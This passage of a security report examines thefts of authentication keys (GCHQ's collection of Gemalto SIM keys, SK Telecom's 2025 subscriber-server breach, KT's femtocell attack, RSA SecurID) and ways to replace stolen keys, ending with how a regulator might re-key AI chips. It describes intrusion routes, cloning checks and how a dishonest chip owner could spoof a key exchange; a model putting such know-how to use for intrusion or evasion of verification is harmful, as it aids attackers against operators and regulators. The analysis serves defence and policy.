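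Some SIM suppliers' employees may also be counted in other rows of the table. GCHQ noted that people with addresses at providers such as Gmail and Yahoo might work for any of the other organisations. If all 298 associations with those providers belonged to SIM suppliers' staff, the suppliers' share would rise from 2% to almost 20%. The true share was probably much lower, but we can't rule out that figure from the table.

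The automated search also excluded files that GCHQ had opened by recovering a password, although its analysts could find those by hand. If SIM suppliers protected their files with weak passwords more often than other organisations, the table would make the suppliers look safer than they were.

Gemalto wrote that, according to GCHQ, SIM suppliers' strong encryption made the other groups more vulnerable. GCHQ had said only that the low number "could indicate" greater use of strong encryption. It also advised the team to check that its list of targets at SIM suppliers was up to date, so an outdated list may also explain why the suppliers appeared so rarely.

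The table supports Gemalto on a narrower point, because it shows that operators and their equipment suppliers appeared in the intercepted traffic far more often than GCHQ had expected. Even if a card maker encrypts its deliveries perfectly, an engineer at the operator can still email the keys to a supplier when something goes wrong.

### The official responses

GCHQ would not comment on the operation but said that its work was lawful, necessary and proportionate. The NSA did not comment. Gemalto's chief executive, Olivier Piou, ruled out legal action because the company's conclusions would be hard to prove in court and suing a state was slow and expensive.

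The Dutch government had to respond because Gemalto had its legal headquarters in Amsterdam. According to Electrospaces, only about 30 people worked there, and the company's other Dutch site personalised bank cards, so neither was a likely place to look for SIM keys. Gerard Schouw, an MP for the opposition party D66, raised the matter during question hour (*Vragenuur*) in the lower house, the Tweede Kamer. D66 later asked in writing why the interior minister would neither confirm nor deny the report, according to a list of questions the Tweede Kamer published.

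Members of parliament also asked whether people should replace their SIM cards, because parliament's own IT department had offered to exchange the members' cards. The minister replied on 26 February in a letter, AIVD's *Simkaarten Gemalto* (2015), that the department had made the offer on its own initiative and not on the advice of the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service. He saw no reason to recommend replacement. He referred members to statements Gemalto and Vodafone had made the day before, according to a translation on cyberwar.nl. So the government was relying at least partly on Gemalto's six-day inquiry, before any investigation of its own.

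In March, the minister was asked how many keys the NSA might have. He said in answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2015) that he had asked the AIVD to investigate, which would probably take several months. He also conceded that the AIVD might receive information that a foreign service had obtained by methods illegal under Dutch law, because intelligence services do not tell each other where their information comes from. The AIVD's findings on Gemalto do not seem to have become public.

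Australia's Privacy Commissioner opened an investigation, and opposition politicians in Germany said they were starting one. China Mobile, the world's largest operator by customers, said it was also investigating. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the European Parliament's chief negotiator on data protection law, said the hack was obviously based on illegal activities, according to Statewatch's *NSA-GCHQ*. Deutsche Telekom changed the encryption algorithms on its Gemalto cards, The Intercept reported. The keys stayed the same. There was no general recall of SIM cards.

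### Delivering keys more safely

Strong encryption protects a key file against interception. With a program such as PGP, the card maker encrypts the file with the operator's public key, and only the operator's private key can decrypt it. A spy who copies the file in transit cannot read it without breaking into the maker's or the operator's computers. Gemalto recommended in 2015 that companies systematically encrypt such data in transit and in storage.

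If the card maker encrypts the file of SIM keys with one of today's common public-key methods, an agency that recorded the file could recover the keys once it had a large quantum computer. A shared secret can therefore lose its resistance to quantum computers on the way to the verifier, unless the sender uses quantum-resistant encryption or carries the file by hand.

Newer phones often have an eSIM, a chip that can receive a subscription over the internet. The operator's server sends the chip a profile containing the subscriber's identity and key. Before sending it, the server checks the chip's certificate to confirm that the chip is genuine and secure, then encrypts the profile so that only that chip can read it. The operator still keeps a copy of the key.

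In July 2025, Security Explorations, a Polish research company, reported that it had broken into an eSIM chip made by Kigen and extracted the private key for the chip's certificate. The company could then pose as a genuine chip, download profiles from several operators and read the secrets in them. It also reported that it had cloned a test subscription with Orange in Poland. Kigen released a fix and said that an attacker would first need physical access to a chip and would also have to use publicly known test keys.

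This attack is much slower than copying a file with hundreds of thousands of keys, because it obtains profiles one at a time and the attacker normally needs an activation code for each. But it weakens the assumption that breaking one device exposes only that device's key. The operators' servers trusted the chip's certificate, so an attacker with the key from one broken chip could obtain secrets that had never been on that chip.

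## The theft of SIM keys from SK Telecom's subscriber servers

GCHQ listed mobile operators' authentication servers among its sources of SIM keys. In April 2025 intruders took keys from servers of that kind at SK Telecom, whose network had about 23 million users. The operator's working database held the keys in readable form, so the intruders did not need to intercept a file or break into a card factory. South Korean officials examined the company's computers and published their findings, so this theft is much better documented than the earlier ones.

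### From the first malware to the theft

A team of officials and outside experts led by the science ministry presented its final findings on 4 July 2025. It had checked all 42,605 of SK Telecom's servers and found 33 types of malware on 28 of them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025). In May the team had dated the first malware to June 2022, but in its final findings it changed the date to 6 August 2021.

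Asia Business Daily's *Government*, a report on the July briefing, traces the intrusion to an internet-connected server in the network that SK Telecom used to manage its systems. That server held user names and passwords for other servers in plain text. The intruders used these to reach a subscriber server in December 2021 and installed BPFDoor, a backdoor that let them control the machine without logging in normally. On 18 April 2025 they copied 9.82 gigabytes of SIM data from three subscriber servers.

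Asia Business Daily's *SKT Subscriber Phone Numbers and Identification Keys Leaked* explains that BPFDoor makes an intruder's communications hard to detect by misusing a Linux function for monitoring network traffic. Variants of it made up 27 of the 33 types of malware. But the intruders also owed much of their success to ordinary neglect by SK Telecom. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the country's privacy regulator, published the results of its own three-month investigation in August. Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025) lists the main failings. SK Telecom ran its internet, management, core and internal networks as one. Its management servers could connect to the subscriber servers although they had no need to, and anyone who reached the subscriber servers could read the data without a password.

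The intruders installed malware by exploiting DirtyCow, a flaw in Linux. A fix and a public warning had appeared in October 2016, but SK Telecom installed a vulnerable version the following month and did not update it until April 2025. The flaw used in the RSA theft had no fix at the time.

The company also missed a warning. On 23 February 2022, about two months after the intruders entered the subscriber server, one of SK Telecom's servers restarted abnormally. Staff investigated but checked only one of six logs, and the company did not report the restart to the authorities, although the law required it to. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who presented the findings, said checking the other five logs could have revealed BPFDoor on the subscriber server. The company would then have had three years to remove the intruders before they took the keys.

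Officials disagree about how much SK Telecom knew at that point. In its August 2025 decision, the PIPC said the company had confirmed in February 2022 that hackers had accessed the subscriber server, but had failed to look for more malware. But according to 안세준 (2026), in *'개인정보 유출' SKT 1348억, KT 540억⋯"매출 산정·유출 규모 달라"*, a PIPC investigator told reporters in July 2026 that this was not a case of a company knowing about malware in 2022 and failing to report or deal with it. The ministry's account, which is the most specific, is that the company knew something was wrong with a server and did not look far enough to find out what.

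SK Telecom confirmed the leak on 19 April 2025, the day after the copying. It told the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) on 20 April and the PIPC on 22 April, according to Financial News' *Personal Information Committee "SKT Group Dispute Mediation Application Received"* (2025). The ministry concluded that the company reported the leak too late. It also found that SK Telecom violated an order to preserve forensic data, and planned to refer the matter for criminal investigation, according to MLex's *South Korea holds SK Telecom liable for massive USIM data leak* (2025).

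In May the PIPC's chairman, Koh Haksoo, said the stolen data had left via Singapore (Asia Business Daily, *Goh Haksoo, Personal Information Commission Chair, on SKT Incident*, 2025). The thieves could have rented or hijacked a server there from anywhere, so the route does not identify them.

### Millions of keys in plain text

Both official investigations found that SK Telecom had stored its customers' keys (Ki) without encryption. The PIPC counted 26,144,363 of them. Mobile industry guidance recommends encrypting these keys, and SK Telecom's two main competitors did so, LG Uplus since 2011 and KT since 2014. The PIPC found that SK Telecom knew its competitors encrypted their keys but had not done the same.

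The official totals differ because the ministry counted about 26.96 million IMSIs, while the PIPC counted 23,244,649 users. One person can have several SIMs, and officials said the IMSI figure includes those in smart watches and other connected devices (Kan, 2025, *Nearly 27 million mobile fingerprints leaked in South Korean telecom data breach*).

Encryption might not have protected the SIM keys. The subscriber server has to decrypt them for use, and if the decryption key is on the same server, an intruder who controls the server can take it too. SK Telecom's intruders had more than three years to look for it. Encryption would have helped much more if the decryption key had been somewhere they could not reach. KT and LG Uplus encrypted their SIM keys, but that doesn't show that they kept the decryption keys out of an intruder's reach.

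### How small the theft was

Dividing 9.82 gigabytes by 26.96 million IMSIs gives the size of an average record:

9,820,000,000 / 26,960,000 ≈ 364 bytes.

The stolen data for each subscriber would fill about three or four lines of text and covered 25 types of data. Four of them, including the phone number and the IMSI, could help someone clone a SIM card, according to the ministry's first findings. The other 21 were details SK Telecom needed to manage its SIMs.

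A thief who wanted only the identities and keys could have taken far less than 9.82 gigabytes. A 128-bit key takes up 16 bytes and an IMSI fits in 8, so 26.96 million pairs come to about 650 megabytes, which fits on a single CD. At 100 megabits a second, sending all 9.82 gigabytes would take about 13 minutes, and sending only the identities and keys would take less than a minute.

An alarm for unusually large transfers is therefore a poor defence, because a mobile operator's customers move this much data all the time. Monitoring where data comes from makes more sense, because a subscriber server answers queries about one customer at a time and would not normally need to send millions of records to the internet. SK Telecom had an intrusion detection system, but the PIPC found that nobody was properly monitoring its records of abnormal activity.

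### Evidence of misuse

The ministry reported after each of its three rounds of findings that it had found no damage from SIM cloning. SK Telecom also claimed, a month after the theft, that there had been no secondary damage (SKT's *불법복제 등 해킹 피해 차단하는 ‘고객 안심 패키지’ 마련* (2025)). When the PIPC later defended its fine in court, it relied on an experiment with a cloned card and did not point to any victims.

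This is good evidence that nobody used the keys for large-scale fraud, because customers who lost money or stopped receiving calls would have complained. It is only weak evidence against espionage, because an operator cannot detect someone who only eavesdrops with a stolen key. The intruders stayed hidden for more than three years and committed no known fraud, which is circumstantial evidence that they were spies rather than ordinary criminals.

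The theft that investigators found may not have been the first, because the intruders controlled a subscriber server from December 2021 and could have copied keys at any time after that. In May 2025 investigators announced that they had also found malware on a server holding 291,831 IMEIs, the serial numbers that identify individual phones. They saw no sign that this data had leaked between 2 December 2024 and 24 April 2025, but they had no firewall logs from 15 June 2022 to 2 December 2024.

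### The checks against a cloned SIM

The IMEIs mattered because SK Telecom's main defence against clones was to tie each SIM to one phone. When a phone connects, it reports its IMEI, and the network compares it with the one registered for that customer. If the thief puts a cloned SIM into another phone, the IMEIs don't match and the network refuses the connection.

This service existed before the theft, but only 50,000 customers had signed up, about 0.2% of those affected. The ministry said the fraud detection system protecting everyone else could not block every kind of SIM cloning. SK Telecom extended the service to all customers on 14 May, 26 days after the intruders copied the keys. It had started offering free replacement SIMs on 28 April.

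The check works only if the IMEI stays secret, and an IMEI is easier to obtain than a key. Phones report it to the network, and a thief's device can report any number. At first, the government and SK Telecom assured customers that no IMEIs had leaked. Asia Business Daily's *Possibility of SKT Customer Device ID Leak Raises Concerns Over Cloned Phones* pointed out that the discovery of the server with 291,831 IMEIs undermined that assurance. Phone makers told the investigators that nobody could copy a phone from its IMEI alone, but even if that is true, a thief does not need a complete copy to pass a check that looks only at the IMEI.

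Investigators identified that server on 11 May and asked SK Telecom to act. According to Asia Business Daily's *Malware Found on SKT Servers Containing Personal Data and IMEI*, the company brought forward an upgrade to its fraud detection and installed it on 18 May. The new version compares several characteristics of the SIM and the phone, and SK Telecom says it also blocks cloned phones. A thief would have to imitate every characteristic it checks, which is harder than copying one number, but how much harder depends on the characteristics.

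The PIPC's experimenters made a clone from the leaked SIM information and connected it to the network. If they used only that information, the thieves had everything a clone requires, including any operator constant. SK Telecom has since replied in court that a clone cannot connect while the customer's real phone is switched on, and that harm was therefore impossible from the outset, according to 조소현 (2026), in *‘1300억 과징금’ SKT, 첫 재판서 “복제 유심 실험, 실제 이용환경과 달라”*.

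KISA had told the court that the real phone was not switched off during the experiment. SK Telecom suspects that the phone was in flight mode or otherwise disconnected, and offered to demonstrate its point in the courtroom with phones and SIM cards. The judges asked the company for research showing how the result depends on the conditions, and asked the PIPC for its own technical opinion.

Even if SK Telecom is right about the experiment, "impossible" is an overstatement. A thief could wait until the customer's phone is off, whether at night, on an aeroplane or because the battery has run out, then connect the clone and receive a bank's login code by text message. The protection would also not prevent eavesdropping.

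### The fine and the lawsuit

On 27 August 2025 the PIPC fined SK Telecom 134.791 billion won (about $91 million) for failing to protect the data, and another 9.6 million won for notifying customers late. The larger fine was the highest under South Korea's data protection law, exceeding the combined total of about 100 billion won for Google and Meta in 2022. The law allows fines of up to 3% of a company's revenue, excluding revenue unrelated to the leak. The PIPC rated the case "very serious", its highest category, because SK Telecom had broken several rules and left many weaknesses open for years.

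The fine comes to about 5,800 won ($4) for each affected user. SK Telecom promised to spend 700 billion won over five years on repairing its security, far more than the fine. It also promised customers discounts and other benefits worth 500 billion won. After the ministry found it at fault, it waived cancellation fees for customers who left by 14 July.

SK Telecom sued to cancel the fine on 19 January 2026, one day before the deadline. According to KBS World's *SK Telecom Files Administrative Suit Challenging Record Fines over Data Breach* (2026), the company was expected to argue that the leak had caused no financial damage and that the company had since put 1.2 trillion won into security and data protection. That figure seems to include the 500 billion won for customer benefits, which do not improve data security.

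The Seoul Administrative Court held its first hearing on 17 September 2026. The dispute over the cloned SIM matters to the case because SK Telecom wants to show that the PIPC overestimated the risk of harm and therefore the seriousness of the violation. The PIPC answered that it had considered the number of people affected as well as the experiment.

### Why KT paid less

In July 2026 the PIPC fined KT, one of SK Telecom's main competitors, 53.979 billion won for a breach in which customers did lose money. The intruders attacked KT through femtocells, small base stations that improve reception in homes and offices. The PIPC (2026) found that they had extracted login credentials from femtocells KT had lost and copied the credentials into fake femtocells. KT had made the credentials valid for ten years and had not restricted the internet addresses from which a femtocell could connect.

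Nearby phones connected to the false femtocells, and the intruders intercepted the calls and text messages carrying codes for approving mobile payments. They had access to KT's network from October 2024 until September 2025, and KT noticed only after customers complained. The intruders also captured phone numbers, IMSIs and IMEIs, so attackers can collect the numbers SK Telecom's check relied on without hacking an operator's server.

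| | SK Telecom | KT |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaked | SIM keys, IMSIs, phone numbers and 22 other types | IMSIs, IMEIs and phone numbers |
| Users affected | 23,244,649 | 16,647 |
| Known financial loss | None | About 240 million won, from 368 people |
| PIPC's category | Very serious | Serious |
| Fine | 134.8 billion won | 54.0 billion won |
| Fine as a share of relevant revenue | About 1.4% | About 0.9% |
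| Fine per affected user | About 5,800 won | About 3.2 million won |

Yang Cheong-sam, the PIPC's secretary general, explained the difference at a briefing on 30 July. KT's relevant revenue was calculated differently, its breach affected far fewer people, and no authentication data had leaked. KT had also compensated customers and corrected the problem quickly. The commissioners considered the financial losses very serious and debated them intensely, but placed the case one category lower.

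Before adjustments, the fine starts at 2.1% to 2.7% of relevant revenue for a very serious violation and 1.5% to 2.1% for a serious one, according to 박준호 (2026), in *KT 과징금 부과율 0.9%…'매우 중대한 위반' 피했다*. Because the fines depend on revenue, KT paid about 560 times as much per affected user as SK Telecom despite the lower rate.

The PIPC thus treated the theft of millions of keys with no known victims as worse than a smaller breach with hundreds of victims. That is sensible, since thieves can use stolen keys long after an investigation ends. But the two cases differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much of the difference in fines was due to the keys.

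The PIPC also found malware, including BPFDoor, on 38 of KT's servers, in a separate case that KT's fine does not cover. KT had known about infections since March 2024 and had not reported them. In April 2025, while officials were checking whether other operators had the malware found at SK Telecom, KT deleted logs from ten servers. The PIPC decided to file a criminal complaint. It could not establish what had happened on the 38 servers because the network logs it needed were unavailable.

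KT received the written decision on its fine in September and had until December 2026 to decide whether to sue, as 박준호 (2026) reported in *KT, 펨토셀 과징금 행정소송 본격 검토...개인정보위 의결서 수령*. The main issues in a lawsuit would probably be KT's security measures and which revenue the PIPC should have counted. KT wanted the PIPC to count only revenue connected with femtocells, but the PIPC used about 5.99 trillion won from KT's 4G and 5G services.

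## Replacing tokens, SIM cards and keys after a theft

Neither SecurID tokens nor ordinary SIM cards had a standard way to accept a new key remotely, so companies had to replace the device to change its key. RSA sent out new tokens and SK Telecom handed out new SIM cards, but both left many of the stolen keys in use and relied on software to detect misuse. No operator appears to have recalled the SIM cards whose keys GCHQ had collected.

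### RSA's new tokens

RSA offered replacement tokens on 6 June 2011, 81 days after it disclosed the theft. In his letter to customers, Coviello offered new tokens to organisations that used SecurID mainly to protect their networks and intellectual property. He offered help with monitoring transactions instead to companies with many scattered users, typically banks whose customers logged in to make payments. Monitoring software checks details such as the device, location and amount, and blocks a payment or requires more proof if something seems unusual.

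The banks' customers therefore kept tokens whose seeds the thieves very likely had. RSA had some reason to treat banks differently, because the attackers seemed to want defence secrets, and a bank would have had to post a new token to every customer. Monitoring also suits banks better, because emptying an account is unusual activity, while a thief reading a weapons manufacturer's documents may look like an employee at work.

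The press reported in June 2011 that Lockheed Martin alone was replacing 45,000 tokens. For each replacement, somebody had to load the new seed into the login server, assign the token to an employee, deliver it and cancel the old token.

### What EMC paid

RSA's parent company, EMC, bore the direct cost, recording a special charge of $66.3 million ($56.2 million after tax) in the second quarter of 2011 (EMC, 2011). The charge was about a third of the security division's revenue for the quarter, but 1.4% of the group's. In March, EMC had told investors that it expected no material effect on its finances.

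Infosecurity Magazine reported that EMC had spent the money on transaction monitoring and new tokens. But it also quoted EMC's chief financial officer, David Goulden, who called the sum an "accrued cost", which can include bills a company expects but has not yet paid. Goulden said the sum covered investigating the attack, strengthening RSA's own systems and helping customers. EMC did not say how much of it was for tokens.

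EMC set aside more than it needed after the theft. Its *Form 8-K* (2012), a stock-market filing from October of that year, lists a release of "excess" reserve worth $18 million after tax. EMC (2013) puts the sum at $23.771 million before tax, more than a third of the original charge. The company released it in the first half of 2012, since its accounts show no release in the third or fourth quarter. If EMC spent the rest, the theft cost it about $42.5 million. EMC did not explain why it had money left over. Perhaps fewer customers than expected asked for new tokens, or each replacement cost less than expected.

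Even the full $66.3 million would understate the total cost of the theft. It excludes the time that customers' staff spent handing out tokens, the cost to companies that suspended remote access, and any sales that RSA lost. EMC booked the whole charge in the second quarter, so it probably also excludes RSA's work in the last two weeks of March.

EMC's accounts do not include the number of tokens replaced. Estimates of the number in circulation ranged from 25 million to 40 million, and $42.5 million divided by that many is between $1 and $2 each. RSA very probably replaced only a fraction of those tokens.

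### The SIM cards that nobody recalled

Gemalto did not mention a recall when it reported on its inquiry in February 2015. Deutsche Telekom changed the algorithms on its Gemalto cards, but not the keys.

Gemalto said most 2G cards in the affected countries were prepaid and lasted only three to six months, which is a fairly good argument against a recall. By 2015, people must have thrown away nearly all the prepaid cards in use during GCHQ's trials in early 2010. But the new cards were safer only if GCHQ had stopped collecting their keys. If an operator's supplier was still sending keys in poorly encrypted files, GCHQ could intercept those too. The argument also does not cover customers on contracts, who may keep a card for years.

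Operators also had no list of the stolen keys. 3GPP's *Study on Long Term Key Update Procedures (LTKUP)* (2019) notes that an operator is likely to replace cards only if it knows somebody has their keys. A thief who only eavesdrops leaves the operator no sign of the theft. To be certain of removing every stolen key in 2015, an operator would have had to replace every card that might have been affected, even though its customers had noticed nothing wrong.

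### SK Telecom's shortage of SIM cards

SK Telecom acted much faster. On 25 April 2025, a week after the intruders copied the keys, its chief executive offered every customer a free replacement SIM card or eSIM, starting on 28 April. According to *SK Telecom offers 23 million customers replacement SIM cards after hacking incident*, the company also promised refunds to customers who had paid for a new card since 19 April.

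SK Telecom did not have nearly enough SIM cards. Customers formed long queues on the first day, and shops put up notices that they had run out. According to Asia Business Daily's *7.7 Million USIM Replacements to Be Completed by Mid-June*, the company had replaced 1 million cards by 5 May, and another 7.7 million customers had reserved a replacement. It planned to obtain 10 million cards by the end of June, but its network had about 23 million users.

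At the same briefing, the company gave a rate of 200,000 to 300,000 replacements a day, but its own totals suggest that it was not yet close to that. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports a total of 1.47 million as of 12 May, which means SK Telecom had replaced only about 70,000 cards a day over the previous week. Another 7.21 million customers were still waiting.

Supplies improved in the second half of May. On 21 May SK Telecom replaced 360,000 cards, its highest daily figure until then, bringing the total to 3.23 million, according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT*. *SK Telecom resumes sign-ups after hacking fallout, braces for subsidy showdown* reported a total of 9.34 million by 24 June. The shortage also cost SK Telecom sales, because the science ministry had barred it from recruiting new customers and lifted the ban only that week, when there were enough cards for new and existing customers.

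The 9.34 million replacements covered about 40% of the 23.2 million affected users. By then, low demand was the main limit on replacements. Asia Business Daily's *SKT Says USIM Replacement Nearly Complete* reported on 19 June that the company had about 1.5 million cards in stock and expected another 10 million in July and August. Meanwhile, replacements had fallen to an average of 30,000 a day. More than two months after the theft, most affected customers probably still had a SIM card with a stolen key.

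Bizhankook estimated that replacing every SIM card would cost 7,700 won per card. The total would be about 189 billion won ($130 million), more than the record fine, for SK Telecom's 22.73 million lines and the 1.87 million that smaller companies sold on its network. At that rate, the 9.34 million cards replaced by late June would have cost about 72 billion won. SK Telecom may have paid less, because 7,700 won is probably what customers pay for a card rather than what it costs to make. But these figures leave out extra staff and lost sales.

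Customers who kept their old SIM cards had to rely on SK Telecom's fraud detection and its protection service, which tied each SIM to one phone. The company told reporters that the service alone could block "100 percent" of illegal cloning. Even if that was true, the service did not prevent eavesdropping with a stolen key.

### The software reset

On 12 May SK Telecom also introduced a reset that changes information on the existing card. Customers had to visit one of the company's shops, but did not have to replace the card or set up their banking certificates again. They could still exchange the card later, according to *SK Telecom debuts USIM reset tech without chip swap*.

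Public descriptions do not make clear whether the reset changed the key. SK Telecom wrote that it changed the card's "authentication information", while Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Sees 23,000 Sign Up for USIM Reset on First Day* said it changed "some user information" to prevent duplication. If the reset changed only the IMSI, a clone with the old IMSI would stop working because the network would not recognise it. But a thief could still decrypt the customer's calls, because the thief could find the right key in a stolen collection without the IMSI.

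If the reset did change the key, it would be the only case here in which a company gave an existing device a new key. Customers still had to bring their phones to a shop.

The option did little to relieve the shortage. About 23,000 customers used it on the first day, roughly a fifth of that day's replacements. On 21 May the number was again 23,000, compared with 360,000 new cards.

### Why customers kept their old cards

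For *Mind the SIM* (2026), Lee, Jin and colleagues, from KAIST and Sungkyunkwan University, interviewed 33 South Korean mobile users, starting in July 2025. They asked what the participants knew about the theft, what they had done about it and how they thought a SIM card worked. Of the SK Telecom customers, nine had replaced their cards, two had only signed up for the protection service and five had done nothing. The paper's text gives their number as 17, but its list of participants contains 16, which matches these answers.

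Of the 33 participants, 29 thought that they faced little risk or that their data had little value, and 31 regarded security incidents as more or less inevitable. One man said that replacing the card took time and money, although SK Telecom was offering it free. A woman in her sixties or older said she was simply tired. Another woman said she trusted the protection service more and had not replaced her card, but the list of participants counts her among those who had, so the numbers are slightly uncertain. The sample is too small to estimate how all customers behaved, but it helps explain why so many did not ask for a free card.

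Some of the participants' doubts were reasonable. The man who mentioned time and money also asked whether a new SIM would solve anything if the problem was a backdoor in the company's system. New keys are stored on the same subscriber servers as the old ones, so intruders who are still there can copy them too. When SK Telecom began replacing cards, investigators had found malware on only a few of its servers. By 19 May they had found it on 23, up from the five announced on 29 April, according to Kan. There is no evidence that anyone stole the new keys, but SK Telecom began issuing them before investigators knew how far the intruders had spread.

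| | RSA, 2011 | Gemalto and its customers, 2015 | SK Telecom, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users were offered | New tokens for corporate networks; transaction monitoring for banks | No known recall | New SIM cards, a software reset, and a check tying each SIM to one phone |
| Time before the general offer | 81 days after disclosure | No offer | 7 days after the theft |
| Devices replaced | No total in EMC's accounts; 45,000 reported at Lockheed Martin | None known | 9.34 million by 24 June, for about 40% of affected users |
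| Direct cost | About $42.5 million to EMC, including its investigation | None known | About 72 billion won ($50 million) to SK Telecom, at 7,700 won a card |

### Why a stolen key cannot protect its replacement

Sending each device a new key over the network would be much cheaper. Suppose the verifier chooses a new key k′, encrypts it with the old key k, adds a MAC computed with k, and sends the result to the device. The device checks the MAC, decrypts k′ and starts using it.

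Sending a device a new key k′ encrypted under its current key k works well if nobody else has k. A thief who has k and records the message can also decrypt k′. Sending only a random number r, from which both sides compute k′ = F(k, r), does not help, because the thief can do the same calculation. More frequent updates help only if the thief fails to record one.

The thief can also forge an update that installs a key of their choosing, because the device accepts any message with a valid MAC. The device then accepts the thief's messages and rejects those from the real verifier, which no longer has the right key. Stronger encryption would not solve this, because the device cannot distinguish between two holders of the same key.

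A safe update therefore needs something the thief doesn't have, which could be another secret, a new public-key exchange that the thief doesn't intercept, or physical access to the device. For SIM cards, 3GPP examined six proposals, each of which uses one or more of these.

### Keeping a spare key elsewhere

Operators use separate keys to update SIM cards over the air, and these could protect a new Ki. However, most existing cards probably cannot change Ki this way, because 3GPP does not standardise how a card stores it. The update keys also come from the same factory as Ki, and GCHQ listed both among the things it could take from operators' servers. 3GPP warns against sending both kinds of key by the same route.

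Another method is to put several keys into each card at the factory and give the operator only one. ETSI's *Study on detailed Long Term Key Update Process (LTKUP) detailed solutions* (2024) sets out how an operator would switch to a spare:

1. The operator asks the factory for a new key for a particular card. The factory sends back one of the spares, together with a command that contains the spare's index number.
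2. The operator sends the command to the card. The card prepares to switch, but continues to use its old key.
3. The operator loads the new key into its subscriber server and sends the card a challenge computed with that key.
4. The card finds that the challenge does not match its old key and tries the spare. If the MAC is correct, it makes the spare its active key and may delete the old one.
5. If the MAC is wrong, the card keeps the old key and counts the failure. After too many failures it cancels the switch.

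The new key is already on the card, so it is never sent there. A thief who intercepts the command learns only which spare the operator has chosen. The factory can also protect the command with another key that it never gives to anyone.

This would have helped SK Telecom, where intruders took keys from the operator's own servers, as long as the company removed the intruders before loading the spare keys. It would not help after a theft from the factory, where the thief could take the spares too. If RSA had put spare seeds into its tokens and stored copies of them with the original seeds, the attackers could have stolen both sets.

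### Agreeing on a new key

The card and the operator can also create a new key with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, the method that gives mobile connections forward secrecy. They use the old key to authenticate the exchange and then compute

new Ki = F(result of the exchange, old Ki).

A thief who has the old key but only listens to the exchange can't compute its result, and so can't find the new key. As with the forward secrecy extension, an attacker with a quantum computer would still need the old key.

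A thief who has the old key can still get between the card and the operator and carry out a separate key exchange with each. This leaves the card and the operator with different new keys, so the thief has to stay between them and translate during every later authentication. If the thief stops, the card can no longer connect. 3GPP considers this attack much harder in practice than eavesdropping with a stolen key.

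An operator could run the exchange soon after a customer first uses a card, without waiting for a theft. Copies of the original key at the factory and in its delivery files would then be useless for later calls. An early exchange would have defeated much of GCHQ's interception, unless the agency was ready to intervene in each exchange. It offers less protection against a theft like SK Telecom's, because the operator stores the new key in its subscriber server.

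3GPP lists seven ways in which keys might leak and concludes that the exchange fully addresses three of them: a breach at the factory, interception on the way to the operator, and tampering with cards before sale. The exchange reduces the risk from intruders, dishonest employees and mistakes at the operator. It does not help if somebody briefly borrows a customer's card and extracts the key.

The method also has drawbacks. It works only if the card can carry out the exchange, and the subscriber server must accept key changes from outside, which gives attackers something new to exploit.

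### Replacing an eSIM profile or using certificates

A customer with an eSIM can delete the old profile and download a new one with a different key. The chip's certificate protects the download, so it doesn't depend on the stolen key. But the customer has to agree to the change and may lose data stored in the old profile. 3GPP considered this workable for consumers' phones, but not for machines with no user to confirm the change.

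A similar proposal would put certificates into ordinary SIM cards and use them to protect new keys. That would require a regional or worldwide system for issuing certificates, and each card would hold another permanent secret that someone could steal.

### What 3GPP decided

In its study, 3GPP described the loss of security after a theft of permanent keys as "catastrophic". It found no standard way to replace only the keys, whether for one customer or for a whole batch. An operator's only remedy was to issue new cards or eSIM profiles. 3GPP also noted that replacing even one card can be expensive if it is in a machine that is hard to reach or open.

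3GPP concluded that its binding standards did not need to include a method for updating SIM keys. It recommended only that a further technical report describe two methods in detail: storing spare keys in the card, and running a Diffie-Hellman exchange through over-the-air messages. That report, as published by ETSI, still leaves some message formats unspecified. Both methods require changes to SIM cards and to the operator's systems, so an operator cannot use them to replace the keys in ordinary cards already in customers' phones.

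Updating permanent keys does not seem to have become a higher priority since then. The contents list in the February draft of 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026) has an entry for the system of keys in 6G networks but none for updating permanent ones. The draft was at an early stage, so 3GPP may still add the subject.

### Keys in fuses

An AI chip in a server is more like the hard-to-reach machine than the phone. A SIM card is easy to remove from its holder, but a chip secret would be part of the processor. Manufacturers often store such keys in fuses, which are tiny elements in the silicon that each hold one bit. A current can change a fuse, but the change can't be undone, so nobody can later overwrite the key with a new random one.

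A designer can make a chip's key replaceable before the chip goes into production. The chip could have spare keys, each using 256 fuses, plus one fuse per key to mark it as retired. Or it could store a new key in rewritable memory, encrypted with a storage key that it generated itself and never revealed. Encrypting the new key with the stolen one would not protect it from an owner who had the stolen key and could read the memory. If a chip has only one key in fuses and nowhere safe to put another, the owner has to replace the processor.

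Getting the new key to the right chip is harder, because the chip's owner may be trying to deceive the regulator. 3GPP could assume that mobile customers want working phones. If a thief takes over a key exchange and then disappears, the phone loses service and the customer complains, but a dishonest chip owner would not report the same failure to the regulator.

Suppose an owner has obtained a chip's stolen key and wants to move the chip to a country where it is not allowed. When the regulator starts a Diffie-Hellman exchange to replace the key, the owner answers from an ordinary computer, using the old key to pass as the chip. The regulator now shares its new key with that computer and believes that it has secured the chip. The owner does not have to translate messages between the regulator and the real chip, because the computer can answer without it.

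Spare keys work better against such an owner. The regulator can send challenges that require a spare key, and only the real chip can answer them, as long as the thief did not also get the copies of the spare keys held by the regulator or the manufacturer. The owner can block the messages, but then the chip fails to answer, which gives the regulator a reason to investigate.

Physical access also works, if an inspector can connect trusted equipment directly to the chip, because the inspector then doesn't need the old key to know which chip is answering. But this would take a lot of work. If a data centre has 100,000 chips, eight to a server, and each server takes half an hour, the 12,500 servers would take 6,250 hours, or about eight weeks for a team of 20 working eight hours a day. The owner would also have to take the servers out of use in turn.

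SK Telecom reached more than 300,000 SIM replacements a day because customers brought their phones to its more than 2,600 shops. A regulator would have to go to the chips, and some might be in countries where it has no right to inspect them.

Failed updates are another problem. 3GPP warns that if a SIM card and its network end up with different keys, the customer may lose all service except emergency calls and need a new card. Similarly, a chip whose key no longer matched the regulator's copy could not prove its identity, and the regulator could not tell remotely whether the update had failed or the owner had removed the chip.

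The spare-key method reduces this risk because the device keeps its old key until it receives a valid challenge made with the new one. The regulator still has to decide when to stop accepting old keys. Until it does, a thief can still impersonate any chip that has not changed to its new key. After that, every chip still using its old key will fail the regulator's checks, including those that honest owners had kept powered off or in storage.

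## What a regulator's database of chip secrets would hold and what its theft would allow

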